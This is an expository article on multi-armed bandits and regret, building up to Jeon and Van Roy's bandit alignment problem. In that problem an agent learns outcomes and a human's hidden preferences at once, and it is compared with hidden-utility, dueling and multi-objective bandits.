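# Learning an environment and a human's preferences at the same time: exploration in bandits with a hidden reward

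## Bandits, regret and beliefs

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, an agent, which may be a person or a program, picks one of several options without knowing each option's average reward. The options are called arms, after the levers of slot machines. The agent can learn about an arm only by trying it, and each time it tries a poor arm, it gives up the higher reward it could have expected from a better one. The model goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson on medical trials, where the arms are treatments and patients bear the harm of trying poor ones. It is now also used to choose advertisements, prices and news headlines.

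In the ordinary bandit problem, the agent sees its reward after every choice. In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) study a harder version motivated by AI alignment. Their agent sees the outcomes of its choices but never the reward they earned, and it can learn what a human values only by asking, which carries a penalty. They use the same measure of success and test the same exploration rules as theorists of the ordinary bandit.

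### Choosing while learning

Slivkins (2019) sets up the standard bandit problem in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* with K arms and T steps, where T is the horizon. At each step the agent picks an arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn from that arm's fixed distribution. The agent does not see what rewards the other arms would have given, so it learns nothing about an arm it never picks.

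Exploitation means picking the arm that looks best on present evidence, and exploration means picking an arm to learn about it. How much exploration is worthwhile depends on the horizon. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2013), in *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits*, give the example of a diner with an unfamiliar menu. In a foreign city the diner is unlikely to visit again, it makes sense to order the familiar dish. In a new restaurant close to home, trying something new is more useful because the diner can order a good discovery again on every later visit.

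A greedy agent always picks the arm with the best average reward so far and never explores on purpose. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, arm B gives 1 with probability 0.1, and both give 0 otherwise. The agent doesn't know these probabilities, and it tries each arm once before it turns greedy. With probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, A gives 0 and B gives 1 on these first trials. The agent then keeps picking B, whose average falls towards 0.1 but always stays above 0 because of its early success. A's average stays at 0, so the agent never tries A again, which is the only way it could discover its mistake.

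The first two trials come out the other way with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, in which case A leads at once and the agent makes no further mistakes. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives the same two probabilities for its own example. On average the loss grows in proportion to time, but it differs greatly between lucky and unlucky runs.

This can happen even when the arms are closer together. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) simulated three arms with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, in 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps each. If the worst arm succeeds on its first two trials, a greedy agent that initially expected 0.5 from every arm keeps choosing it. Further trials lower the agent's estimate for that arm to about 0.7, but its estimates for the untried arms remain at 0.5, so the evidence seems to confirm its choice.

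### Regret and how fast it grows

Total reward is a poor basis for comparing rules, since an agent may earn a lot merely by facing generous arms. Regret corrects for this. Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a and M for the largest of these means. If the agent picks arms a₁, a₂ and so on, its regret over T steps is

R(T) = M·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

The comparator, an ideal agent that knows the best arm and always picks it, earns M·T on average. Reverdy and colleagues point out that only an omniscient observer can measure regret, since the agent does not know M and cannot compute its own. In the two-arm example, each pick of B adds 0.8 to regret. The unlucky start has probability 0.01, so it contributes about 0.01 × 0.8 × T = 0.008·T to expected regret.

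Theorists mostly study how regret grows with the horizon and ignore constants. With every constant set to 1, the most important growth rates are as follows.

| Regret grows like | Regret at T = 10,000 | Average loss per step | Regret at T = 1,000,000 | Average loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 10,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| T^(2/3) | 464 | 0.046 | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| √T | 100 | 0.010 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

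The average loss per step never shrinks under linear growth, but it tends to zero under either of the slower rates, where a horizon a hundred times longer divides it by 4.6 or by 10. Constants still matter at any particular horizon, so a rule with linear regret can look fairly good in a short experiment. The greedy agent's regret of 0.008·T is 80 at 10,000 steps, which is less than √T, and 8,000 at 1,000,000 steps, which is eight times √T.

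Explore-then-exploit, which gathers information for a set number of steps and then always chooses the arm that looks best, has regret that grows as T^(2/3). Slivkins derives this rate for two arms roughly as follows, leaving out logarithmic factors. The agent tries each arm N times. An average over N trials misses the true mean by about 1/√N, so if the agent commits to the wrong arm, that arm is probably worse by no more than about 1/√N, and the remaining steps add at most about T/√N to the regret. The trials themselves add at most N. Increasing N raises the second bound and lowers the first, and the two are equal at N = T^(2/3). At a horizon of 1,000,000, the agent therefore tries each arm 10,000 times, even if the first hundred trials have already shown that one is much worse.

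An agent that checks its results as they arrive can stop exploring sooner. It might alternate the two arms and drop one as soon as the plausible ranges for their means no longer overlap. If the ranges still overlap after t steps, the arms differ by no more than about 1/√t, so the loss up to that point is at most about t × 1/√t = √t. For K arms, Slivkins obtains regret of order √(KT log T). He also proves that little improvement is possible in general, because for every rule, and every K and T, there is some bandit on which expected regret is at least of order √(KT). The proof uses bandits in which one arm is better than the rest by about √(K/T), a gap too small to detect reliably in T steps.

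That hard bandit changes with the horizon. For a fixed bandit, a good rule's regret grows only like log T, with a constant that becomes large when the arms are close together. Worst-case regret is regret on the problem that is hardest for the agent at the given horizon. Prior-averaged regret, or Bayesian regret, is the average over problems drawn from the agent's prior beliefs, and it can be much lower for a simple rule. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) proves that, for the most favourable priors it treats, a sequential version of greedy choice has prior-averaged regret of at most order T/K while K is below √T, and order √T once K is larger, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm drops a disappointing arm and tries a new one, and among very many arms it is likely to find a nearly perfect one that keeps its lead. With two arms,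 T/K is still linear in T, so the guarantee is no better than the trivial linear bound.

### Beliefs about a yes/no probability

To explore well, an agent has to track how sure it is, which an average does not record. Two successes in five trials and four hundred in a thousand give the same average. For an arm that pays 1 or 0 with an unknown success probability p, the agent usually represents its belief about p with a beta distribution. Beta(α, β) has density proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1) for p between 0 and 1, and its mean is α/(α+β). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every value of p is equally credible. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) explains that Bayes' rule then reduces to counting, with each success adding one to α and each failure adding one to β.

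Suppose the agent starts with the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), and observes two successes and then a failure. Its belief becomes Beta(2, 1), then Beta(3, 1) and finally Beta(3, 2), and the mean moves from 1/2 to 2/3, to 3/4 and back to 3/5. The final belief would be the same if the observations came in a different order. The standard deviation, which measures the belief's spread, falls from 0.289 to 0.194 after the two successes. It then rises slightly, to 0.200, because the failure was surprising, although more data narrow a belief on average.

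### Thompson sampling and optimism

Thompson sampling picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, given current beliefs. When those beliefs are beta distributions, the agent can do this easily by drawing one random value of p from its belief about each arm and picking the arm with the highest value.

Optimism is another way to achieve the same goal. The agent computes an upper confidence bound for each arm, the highest mean that is plausible given the data, and picks the arm with the largest bound. In Slivkins's version, the bound is the arm's average plus √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried the arm. The added term shrinks as n grows.

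Russo and colleagues describe an agent that has tried arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and arm 3 only five times, with 2 successes. A greedy agent stays with arm 1. Thompson sampling picks the arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The 0.18 is the probability that arm 3's success rate exceeds 0.6, given the agent's belief about that rate, which is Beta(3, 4) if the prior was flat. With a horizon of 10,000, Slivkins's formula gives the arms upper confidence bounds of about 0.74, 0.54 and 2.32, so an optimistic agent tries arm 3 next. It would drop arm 3 after about 160 trials if that arm's average stayed at 0.4. Neither rule wastes trials on arm 2, whereas an agent that explored by picking arms at random would try arm 2 as often as arm 3.

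*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a regret bound of order √(KT ln T) for Thompson sampling with beta priors, the same order that Slivkins proves for optimism. Both rules achieve this bound by trying only actions that might still be the best.

This economy can also be a weakness, as Russo and Van Roy (2014) show in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* with an example they call somewhat contrived. One of K arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An extra arm gives 1/(2j), where j is the number of the winning arm, so a single pull of it would reveal j. But its reward is never more than 1/2, so it cannot be the best arm, and neither Thompson sampling nor optimism ever picks it. Both instead try the K arms one at a time. With K = 100 and each of those arms equally likely to be the winner, they make 49.5 wasted pulls on average, each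 adding one unit of regret, while pulling the extra arm once would add less than one unit.

### Information gain

The extra arm offers information, and an agent must quantify that information to take it into account. Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty from an observation. Entropy measures the uncertainty as the average of −ln(probability) over the possibilities, in nats. Information gain is also called mutual information and can be calculated in two equivalent ways. It is the expected fall in uncertainty about p when the agent sees the result, or the uncertainty about the result beforehand minus the average uncertainty about it that would remain for someone who knew p.

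The second way is easier for a single yes/no observation under the flat prior. Success and failure are equally likely beforehand, so the uncertainty about the result is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Someone who knew p would still face an uncertainty of −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p). Each of these two terms averages 1/4 as p runs from 0 to 1, so together they average 1/2. The information gain is

ln 2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.193 nats.

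Over two thirds of the uncertainty about the result is thus plain chance, from which the agent learns nothing about p. If the agent knows that a coin is fair, the next toss is maximally uncertain and the information gain is zero. A particular result may leave the agent less certain about p than before, as the failure after two successes did, but the agent's uncertainty averaged over the possible results never increases.

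Russo and Van Roy count only information about which action is best. Suppose the agent must choose between the arm with the flat prior and an arm whose mean it knows to be 1/2. Before the trial, either arm is equally likely to be better, an uncertainty of 0.693 nats. A success raises the probability that the unknown arm is better to 3/4, and a failure lowers it to 1/4. Either result reduces the uncertainty to 0.562 nats, a gain of 0.131. The other 0.062 of the trial's 0.193 nats improve the agent's estimate of p but don't help it choose between the arms.

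### Outcomes without rewards

So far, the success or failure the agent observed was itself the reward, so the agent could always tell how well it was doing. Russo and colleagues and Russo and Van Roy treat a more general case, in which the agent observes an outcome and works out the reward using a function it knows from the start. The teaching slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* go further and cover settings where people find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to score either one, though the agent still receives a judgement with every choice.

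In Jeon and Van Roy's problem, the program no longer knows the reward function, and every question it asks the human reduces the total reward. Consider a program that chooses between two painkillers and observes only whether the patient becomes drowsy. After a thousand trials of each, it has seen 600 drowsy patients with the first drug and 400 with the second. Beta updating still works, and gives a precise estimate of how often each drug causes drowsiness, but the program cannot tell which drug is better. Someone who cannot sleep would prefer the first, and someone who has to drive would prefer the second. More trials would not settle the question, because only the human can say how desirable drowsiness is.

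## A bandit whose outcomes and preferences are both unknown

The painkiller program has to learn about the drugs by prescribing them and about the patient by asking. *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this kind of situation as a "hidden-utility bandit". Jeon and Van Roy extended it into a more general model a year later.

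### The hidden-utility bandit

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the model with two arms that produce fruit and two human teachers who can judge it. The agent pulls the first arm and gets an apple, which adds 8 to its total, then pulls the second and gets a banana, which adds 2. It sees the fruit but neither number. On the third step it pulls no arm and asks the more expert teacher which fruit is better. The teacher prefers apples, so the agent pulls the first arm from then on.

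In general, a hidden-utility bandit consists of

- a finite set of items, such as the fruits, which are the possible outcomes of pulling an arm;
- a utility function U, which assigns each item a value within fixed limits;
- a number of arms, each with its own probabilities of producing the items;
- a number of teachers, each with a rationality parameter β and a query cost f;
- a query profile, which fixes how likely each pair of items is to come up for comparison;
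- a discount factor γ, which gives later utilities less weight than earlier ones.

The agent knows everything on this list except the utility function and the arms' probabilities. At each step it either pulls an arm or picks a teacher. If it pulls an arm, it sees an item and earns the item's utility, but doesn't see what that utility is. If it picks a teacher, the query profile generates a pair of items, which the agent can't choose, and the teacher names the better one. The agent tries to maximise the expected discounted sum of utilities, minus a penalty f for its queries. (The formal definition adds f, but the planning problem that Freedman and colleagues derive from it subtracts f in the latest version of their paper, which is clearly what they intend.) In their main experiments f is 0, so the agent loses only the utility it could have earned by pulling an arm instead of querying.

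Teachers make mistakes, and they make more of them when two items are close in value. The probability that a teacher prefers item i to item j is

1 / (1 + e^(−β·(U(i) − U(j)))).

The apple's utility is 6 higher than the banana's. A teacher with β = 0 answers at random, one with β = 0.1 chooses the apple about 65% of the time, and one with β = 1 does so 99.8% of the time. Since the agent knows β, it can infer the gap between the utilities from how often the teacher chooses each fruit. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, point out that this makes mistakes useful, because a teacher who never errs would choose the apple every time, whether the gap was 6 or 0.1. Their model has teachers but no arms, so the agent only has to learn preferences.

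From comparisons, the agent can learn only the differences between utilities. If every utility rose by 10, each teacher would give each answer with the same probability as before, and the arms would keep their ranking. But querying a teacher would become less attractive, because the agent would give up 10 more by not pulling an arm. Freedman and colleagues' basic estimation method therefore assumes that the highest and lowest possible utilities are known and uses them to set the overall level of the estimates.

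### The bandit alignment problem

Jeon and Van Roy keep the choice between acting and asking and leave nearly everything else open. A bandit alignment problem has six elements:

- A_e, a finite set of environment actions, which are the arms;
- A_h, a finite set of queries to the human;
- O, a finite set of observations, which includes the arms' outcomes and the human's answers;
- ρ_φ(o | a), the probability that arm a produces outcome o, which depends on the environment parameter φ;
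- ρ_θ(o | a), the probability that the human answers query a with o, which depends on the preference parameter θ;
- R(a, o, θ), the reward for taking action a and observing o.

The agent starts with prior beliefs about φ and θ. At each step t, it takes an action A_t from either set and observes O_{t+1}. It also earns a reward, R(A_t, O_{t+1}, θ), which it never sees. It knows the function R but not θ, so it can't work out its reward from the outcome. Its next choice may depend on everything it has done and observed so far, and it aims to maximise its long-run average reward per step.

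The environment parameter φ does not appear in R. It affects reward only by changing how likely each outcome is, as when a drug makes the patient drowsy more often. The human's answers depend only on θ. Jeon and Van Roy stress that the human need not know φ, and a patient can say how much she minds drowsiness without knowing which drug causes it more often. The same assumption means the model cannot represent a human who knows more about the world than the agent does. Unless the agent's prior links the two parameters, the agent could learn nothing about φ even from an experienced doctor's answers.

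The definition doesn't specify the reward for a query, though Jeon and Van Roy say that a sensible problem would make it negative. A query can ask for a yes or no, a rating or a comparison, as long as the agent knows how the answer's probabilities depend on θ. The definition therefore covers the hidden-utility bandit, where φ is the arms' probabilities, θ is the utility function, and each teacher is a query whose observation is a pair of items and the teacher's verdict. An arm earns the utility of the item it produces, and a query earns −f. Only the goal differs, since Freedman and colleagues discount later rewards and Jeon and Van Roy average over all of them.

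### The beta-Bernoulli instance

Jeon and Van Roy do their analysis on one simple case. It has N arms with outcomes 0 and 1, and a matching query for each arm. Arm a produces outcome 1 with probability φ_a, and the human answers the matching query with 1 with probability θ_a. The agent starts with the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), for each of these 2N numbers and treats them as independent. A query always earns −1. Arm a earns θ_a when its outcome is 1 and 1 − θ_a when its outcome is 0, so its mean reward is

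φ_a θ_a + (1 − φ_a)(1 − θ_a) = 1/2 + 2(φ_a − 1/2)(θ_a − 1/2).

The left side is also the probability that one outcome of the arm and one answer from the human would match. The right side shows that an arm's mean reward is above 1/2 when φ_a and θ_a lie on the same side of 1/2. The mean reward is 0.82 if both are 0.9 or both are 0.1, and 0.18 if one is 0.9 and the other is 0.1. An arm with θ_a = 1/2 earns 1/2 on average for any φ_a, because the human values its two outcomes equally.

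Jeon and Van Roy do not claim that this reward function is reasonable beyond their example. It gives each arm its own preference parameter, which is odd because a patient might then welcome drowsiness from one painkiller and hate the same drowsiness from another. The agent also has to ask about every arm separately, so it has 16 preferences to learn in their 16-arm experiments. In the hidden-utility bandit, by contrast, an apple is worth 8 whichever arm it comes from, so one answer about apples helps the agent judge every arm that produces them.

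The other oddity is that θ_a is both the value of an outcome and the frequency of an answer. A human who values outcome 1 at 0.9 and outcome 0 at 0.1 answers 1 nine times in ten. A teacher in the hidden-utility bandit with β = 1 would prefer an item worth 0.9 to one worth 0.1 only 69% of the time, and that frequency would change with β. Under Jeon and Van Roy's simpler rule, the agent doesn't need to know how reliable the human is.

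Consider a five-step example with two arms, where φ₁ = 0.8, θ₁ = 0.25, φ₂ = 0.3 and θ₂ = 0.2. The arms' mean rewards are then 0.35 and 0.62. Arm 2 is better because it usually produces outcome 0, which the human prefers. The agent doesn't know any of these values or which arm is better. Outcomes change only its beliefs about φ, and answers change only its beliefs about θ, so it can estimate an arm's mean reward by putting the means of its two beliefs into the formula. The actions in the table follow no particular rule.

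| Step | Action | Agent sees | Reward (hidden for arms) | Estimate for arm 1 afterwards | Estimate for arm 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pull arm 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Ask about arm 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Pull arm 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Ask about arm 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 5 | Pull arm 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

The outcome in step 1 raises the agent's mean belief about φ₁ from 1/2 to 2/3. Its estimate of the arm's reward stays at 1/2 because it has no evidence yet about which outcome the human prefers. The answer in step 2 lowers its mean belief about θ₁ to 1/3, and the estimate becomes 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Steps 3 and 4 do the same for arm 2, with the opposite outcome, and bring its estimate to 5/9. In step 5, another outcome of 0 lowers the mean belief about φ₂ from 1/3 to 1/4. Because the agent already has some evidence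 about θ₂, this outcome changes the reward estimate to 7/12 without a new query.

The agent has earned 0.25 − 1 + 0.80 − 1 + 0.80 = −0.15. It knows that the queries subtracted 2, but it has to estimate the rest, and its final beliefs give a total of about −0.33. An agent that pulled arm 2 five times would earn 3.1 on average. Each query therefore leaves the agent 1.62 worse off on average than pulling arm 2, the better arm. Of that, 1 is the query cost and 0.62 is the average reward it misses by not pulling arm 2 on that step.

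For the ordinary beta-Bernoulli bandit with discounted rewards, an efficiently computable optimal rule is to calculate a score called the Gittins index from each arm's record and pull the arm with the highest score. Jeon and Van Roy note that their problem does not meet the conditions for this rule. The likely reason is that the index requires an arm's record to stay the same until the agent pulls that arm again, whereas here a query changes what the agent knows about an arm it has not pulled.

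### Related models

In several other models, rewards or preferences are also hidden from the agent. These models differ in what the agent doesn't know, what it observes and what it has to give up.

| Model | Unknown to the agent | What it observes | What costs it reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bandit | Mean reward of each arm | Reward of the arm it pulls | Pulling poor arms |
| Bandit with paid feedback | Mean reward of each arm | Reward of the arm it pulls, if it pays | Pulling poor arms, and a fee for each look |
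| Dueling bandit | How likely each arm is to beat each other arm | Winner between two arms it picks | Picking poor arms |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | The reward parameter, which the human knows | The state of the world and the human's actions | Whatever the shared reward function penalises |
| Multi-objective bandit with unknown preferences | Average outcomes of the arms, and how the user weighs the objectives | All objectives for the arm it pulls, plus some sign of the user's preferences | Usually only pulling poor arms |
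| Hidden-utility bandit | Arms' probabilities and items' utilities | An item, or a teacher's comparison | Pulling poor arms, the steps spent on queries, and any fees |
| Bandit alignment problem | φ and θ | An outcome, or the human's answer | Pulling poor arms, the steps spent on queries, and any query costs |

In a bandit with paid feedback, the agent earns the reward of every arm it pulls but sees that reward only if it pays a fee. Each fee therefore gives it a direct sample of the quantity it is trying to maximise. No query in Jeon and Van Roy's problem gives the agent such a sample. From a hundred answers about arm 1, the agent would learn almost exactly what the human wants from that arm, but nothing about whether the arm provides it.

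In a dueling bandit, the agent picks two arms, such as two ways of ranking search results, and learns which one the user prefers instead of receiving a numerical reward. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes the problem as sequential decision-making from pairwise comparisons. Every step is both an action and a question, so the agent never has to decide whether a question is worth a step. It also doesn't need to learn what the arms produce, because the user compares the arms themselves. In the hidden-utility bandit, teachers compare items, so the agent must also learn which arm produces the better ones.

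Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a game in which a human and a robot share a reward. The human knows the reward function, and the robot has to infer it from what the human does. Jeon and Van Roy object that the game assumes both players fully know the environment. This is correct for the original definition, in which both players see the current state of the world and know the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The only thing the robot doesn't know is the parameter of the reward function.

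The restriction is easy to lift, however, in a version of the game where the players need not see the whole state. An unknown feature of the environment can then be treated as part of the state. Freedman and colleagues do this when they turn the hidden-utility bandit into a planning problem. Their state consists of the utility function and the arms' probabilities. It never changes, and the agent never sees it.

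The human's role is a deeper difference between the two models. In the game, the human is a player who can choose actions to teach the robot, while Jeon and Van Roy's human only answers queries, with fixed probabilities. Jeon and Van Roy also object that describing alignment as a game with hidden information leads researchers towards planning methods that become unmanageable in large problems. But this objection concerns the choice of method, and they note that even a simple bandit can be written as a planning problem with hidden information.

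Multi-objective bandits come closest to having both unknowns. In the standard version, set out in *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?* (2026), the agent pulls an arm and sees a list of numbers, one for each objective. *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models* (Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of deploying ambulances, where response time, fuel cost and the drivers' stress all matter. The agent measures all three but does not know how the user would trade them off. It learns this by asking the user which of two lists of averages they prefer.

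The agent in this version pulls an arm at every step, whether or not it also asks a question. Roijers and colleagues call interactions with the user an expensive resource, yet their formula for regret includes no penalty for them. To limit questions, they have the agent draw two utility functions at random from its current beliefs at each step, and ask only if the two functions have different best arms and those arms already differ significantly in the data. They also test a waiting period after each question. An agent in Jeon and Van Roy's problem would have to work out for itself how many questions are worth asking.

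*Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2025) studies two settings in which the agent asks the user no questions. In the first, the user reveals a list of weights, one for each objective, after every pull. The weights arrive whichever arm the agent picks, so the algorithm explores only to learn about the arms. In the second, called hidden preference, the agent sees a score for each objective and an overall score, as in a hotel survey where guests rate the location, the price and the stay as a whole. The weights are hidden, but the overall score is the reward itself, so the agent knows how well it is doing.

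### Whether the problem was new

Jeon and Van Roy conclude by listing challenges that "had not been addressed prior to this work", including simultaneous exploration of the environment and human preferences and the accounting of cumulative reward and regret. As worded, the claim is wrong. In a hidden-utility bandit, the model they say they build on, the agent knows neither the arms' probabilities nor the utilities. It decides at every step which of them to learn about, and tries to maximise a cumulative total that includes the cost of queries.

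Work on multi-objective bandits, which they do not cite, goes back further. In *Interactive Thompson Sampling for Multi-objective Multi-armed Bandits*, Roijers, Zintgraf and Nowé (2017) proposed a rule for learning about the arms while questioning the user. It assumes that the user's utility is a weighted sum of the objectives. They later wrote that it needs about as many pulls as ordinary Thompson sampling with a single objective. In a follow-up, *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits for Any Utility Function*, Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018) begin by stating that the agent "has to simultaneously learn about the environment and the preferences of the user".

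The 2017 version is closer to Jeon and Van Roy's problem than its successors are. It uses a weighted sum, so the utility of an arm's average outcome equals the average utility of its outcomes, and Jeon and Van Roy's agent maximises the latter. The follow-up allows other utility functions and applies them to the averages, so the two can differ. One of its test problems multiplies two objectives, so an arm does well only if both averages are high. If an arm produces (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half, its averages are (0.5, 0.5) and their product is 0.25, but the product for each outcome is 0.

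The 2017 work does not penalize the agent for asking questions. In *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits*, published some months before Jeon and Van Roy's paper, Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024) make the agent choose between pulling an arm and asking the user. They give it one fixed budget for pulls and another for questions, and they judge it only by the arm it recommends at the end. Cumulative reward does not count, so the agent is not penalized for pulling poor arms along the way.

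It is easier to defend the narrower claim that Jeon and Van Roy's paper is the first of these to both count the cost of every query as part of regret and derive bounds on how fast regret grows under particular exploration rules. Freedman and colleagues also include a query cost, but for their simple explore-then-exploit method they prove only that its estimates approach the truth as the number of samples grows, and they evaluate their main algorithm by experiment.

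## Why the two kinds of learning depend on each other

In the beta-Bernoulli problem, the agent can keep separate records of what it has learned about φ and θ without losing accuracy. But it can't choose observations of one without considering the other, because the value of an answer depends on what the agent knows about the arm, and the value of an outcome depends on what it knows about the human.

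### Half the information is worth nothing

An arm's mean reward is 1/2 + 2(φ − 1/2)(θ − 1/2). Jeon and Van Roy give an equivalent formula but do not work out what the product implies for learning. The figures that follow are calculated from their formula and do not appear in their paper.

Suppose the agent has flat beliefs about φ and θ, and can choose between this arm and an alternative that earns 1/2 per step. This is the usual starting point, since every arm's estimated reward is 1/2 at first. If the agent learns φ exactly but nothing about θ, its mean belief about θ is still 1/2, so the product is zero and the agent has no reason to prefer either option. The same is true if it learns θ exactly but nothing about φ.

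An agent that has learned both φ and θ pulls the arm when they lie on the same side of 1/2 and takes the alternative otherwise. Each parameter is on average 1/4 away from 1/2, so when the agent pulls the arm, it gains an average of 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/8 over the alternative. This happens in half of all cases, so knowing both parameters is worth an average of 1/16 of a unit of reward per step.

The same holds for partial knowledge. The gain per step is the average distance of the agent's mean belief about φ from 1/2, multiplied by the same average for θ. For either parameter, this average is 0 before any observation, 1/6 after one, 1/5 after three, and 1/4 when the agent knows the parameter exactly.

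| Gain per step | No answers | 1 answer | 3 answers | Exact θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outcomes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 outcome | 0 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.042 |
| 3 outcomes | 0 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| Exact φ | 0 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.063 |

The agent gets 44% of the largest possible gain from one outcome and one answer together, but it gains nothing from a thousand answers about an arm it has never pulled.

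Two pieces of information are complementary when they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Here, an arm is good if it tends to produce what the human prefers. An outcome is evidence about what the arm tends to produce, and an answer is evidence about what the human prefers. The first outcome and the first answer each give the agent 0.193 nats of information about the parameters. Neither alone gives any information about whether the arm beats the alternative, but together they give 0.032 nats.

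The zeros depend on the flat beliefs. If the agent started with a mean belief of 2/3 that the human prefers outcome 1, outcomes alone would be worth as much as they are in the column for one answer. A program that prescribes painkillers would normally start with a belief like this, since most patients dislike nausea. Answers would still increase the value of outcomes, but outcomes would be useful without them.

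Each question reduces the agent's total reward by 1.5, including the 1/2 it could have earned in that step. Suppose the agent knows that φ = 0.9 for some arm and has no evidence about θ. If the human answers 1, the mean belief about θ rises to 2/3 and the arm's estimated reward rises to 1/2 + 2 × 0.4 × 1/6 = 0.633. The agent then pulls the arm and gains 0.133 per step over the alternative. If the human answers 0, the estimate falls to 0.367, and the agent takes the alternative, so the answer brings no gain. The average gain is 0.067 per step, so the agent recovers the lost reward in about 23 steps.

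For an arm with φ = 0.55, the same calculation gives a gain of 0.0083 per step, so the agent needs 180 steps to recover the reward it gave up to ask the question. The agent learns the same amount about θ from either question. In general, the number of steps is 9 divided by the distance between φ and 1/2.

### How the world decides which question matters

In the beta-Bernoulli problem, the agent only has to decide which arm to ask about. When several arms share the same outcomes, what the agent knows about the arms also affects what kind of question is useful. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), the retitled version of the paper on hidden-utility bandits, gives the example of a program that recommends AI conferences to a PhD student. Each day the program either recommends a conference, and the student reads a paper drawn from it, or asks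 a professor to compare two types of paper. Application papers have a relevance of 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1.

| Conference | Application | Benchmark | Theory | Expected relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| ICML | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5.6 |
| AAAI | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

The program knows neither the relevance scores nor the mix of papers at each conference. ICLR is the best choice, but if application papers had a relevance of 6, ICLR would score 5.0 and ICML 5.2. If a is the relevance of application papers, the two conferences score the same when 0.8a + 0.2 = 0.2a + 4, which gives a ≈ 6.3.

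The program therefore has to learn how strong the student's preferences are as well as their order. The student prefers application papers to benchmark papers and benchmark papers to theory whether a is 6 or 8. ICLR is better than ICML if the gap between application and benchmark papers is more than a third of the gap between benchmark and theory papers.

That condition holds only for these mixes. If ICLR had 60% application papers and 40% theory papers, the threshold would rise to 9, and ICML would be the better choice at the true score of 8. If ICLR had benchmark papers in place of its 20% theory papers, the threshold would be 5, the score of a benchmark paper. The program could then choose between ICLR and ICML by learning which of the two types the student prefers, without learning by how much. A program that knows nothing about the conferences can't tell what it needs to learn about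 the student's preferences.

The program can learn the size of a preference only from a professor who sometimes makes mistakes, as with the apple and the banana. A professor with a rationality β of 0.5 would choose the application paper over the benchmark paper 82% of the time if the gap between them were 3, and 62% of the time if it were 1. After about 20 answers, the difference between these frequencies would be two standard errors.

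Freedman and colleagues say that in their example, asking a noisy professor is sometimes more informative than asking one who is almost always right. The principle is right, but their numbers illustrate it poorly. Their noisy professor has β = 0.01, and would choose the application paper 50.75% of the time for a gap of 3 and 50.25% for a gap of 1. By the same standard, the program would need about 40,000 answers to tell these two rates apart, but their experiments last only 1,000 steps.

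Mistakes reveal the size of a preference only if they become more common as the gap in utility between two options narrows. A professor who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time for every pair would reveal only the order in which they rank the options. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) argues that people's errors often depend on this gap.

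### Learning about the world first

Since only answers carry a query cost, it can make sense to learn about the world first and use that knowledge to choose questions. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Active Reinforcement Learning* about agents that move through a series of states and incur a query cost whenever they choose to see a reward. Such an agent can learn where its actions lead without a query. Krueger and colleagues note that in some situations the optimal agent does so before it learns anything about rewards.

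Krueger and colleagues illustrate this dependence with their "long-Y" environment, a corridor that forks at the end. Every route runs through the corridor, so the rewards there add the same amount to every plan, and knowing them could not change what the agent does. Krueger and colleagues compare the corridor states to the starting position in chess, which occurs exactly once in every game. Only the rewards in the two states at the ends of the fork are worth querying, but an agent that did not yet know the layout might query rewards all along the corridor.

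In a bandit with paid feedback, a pull without a fee reveals nothing, so the agent can't learn anything before it pays. In the bandit alignment problem, the agent sees an outcome even when it doesn't ask for feedback. Until it receives its first answer, it estimates every arm's reward at 1/2, however many outcomes it has seen, so by its own estimates it loses no reward by exploring.

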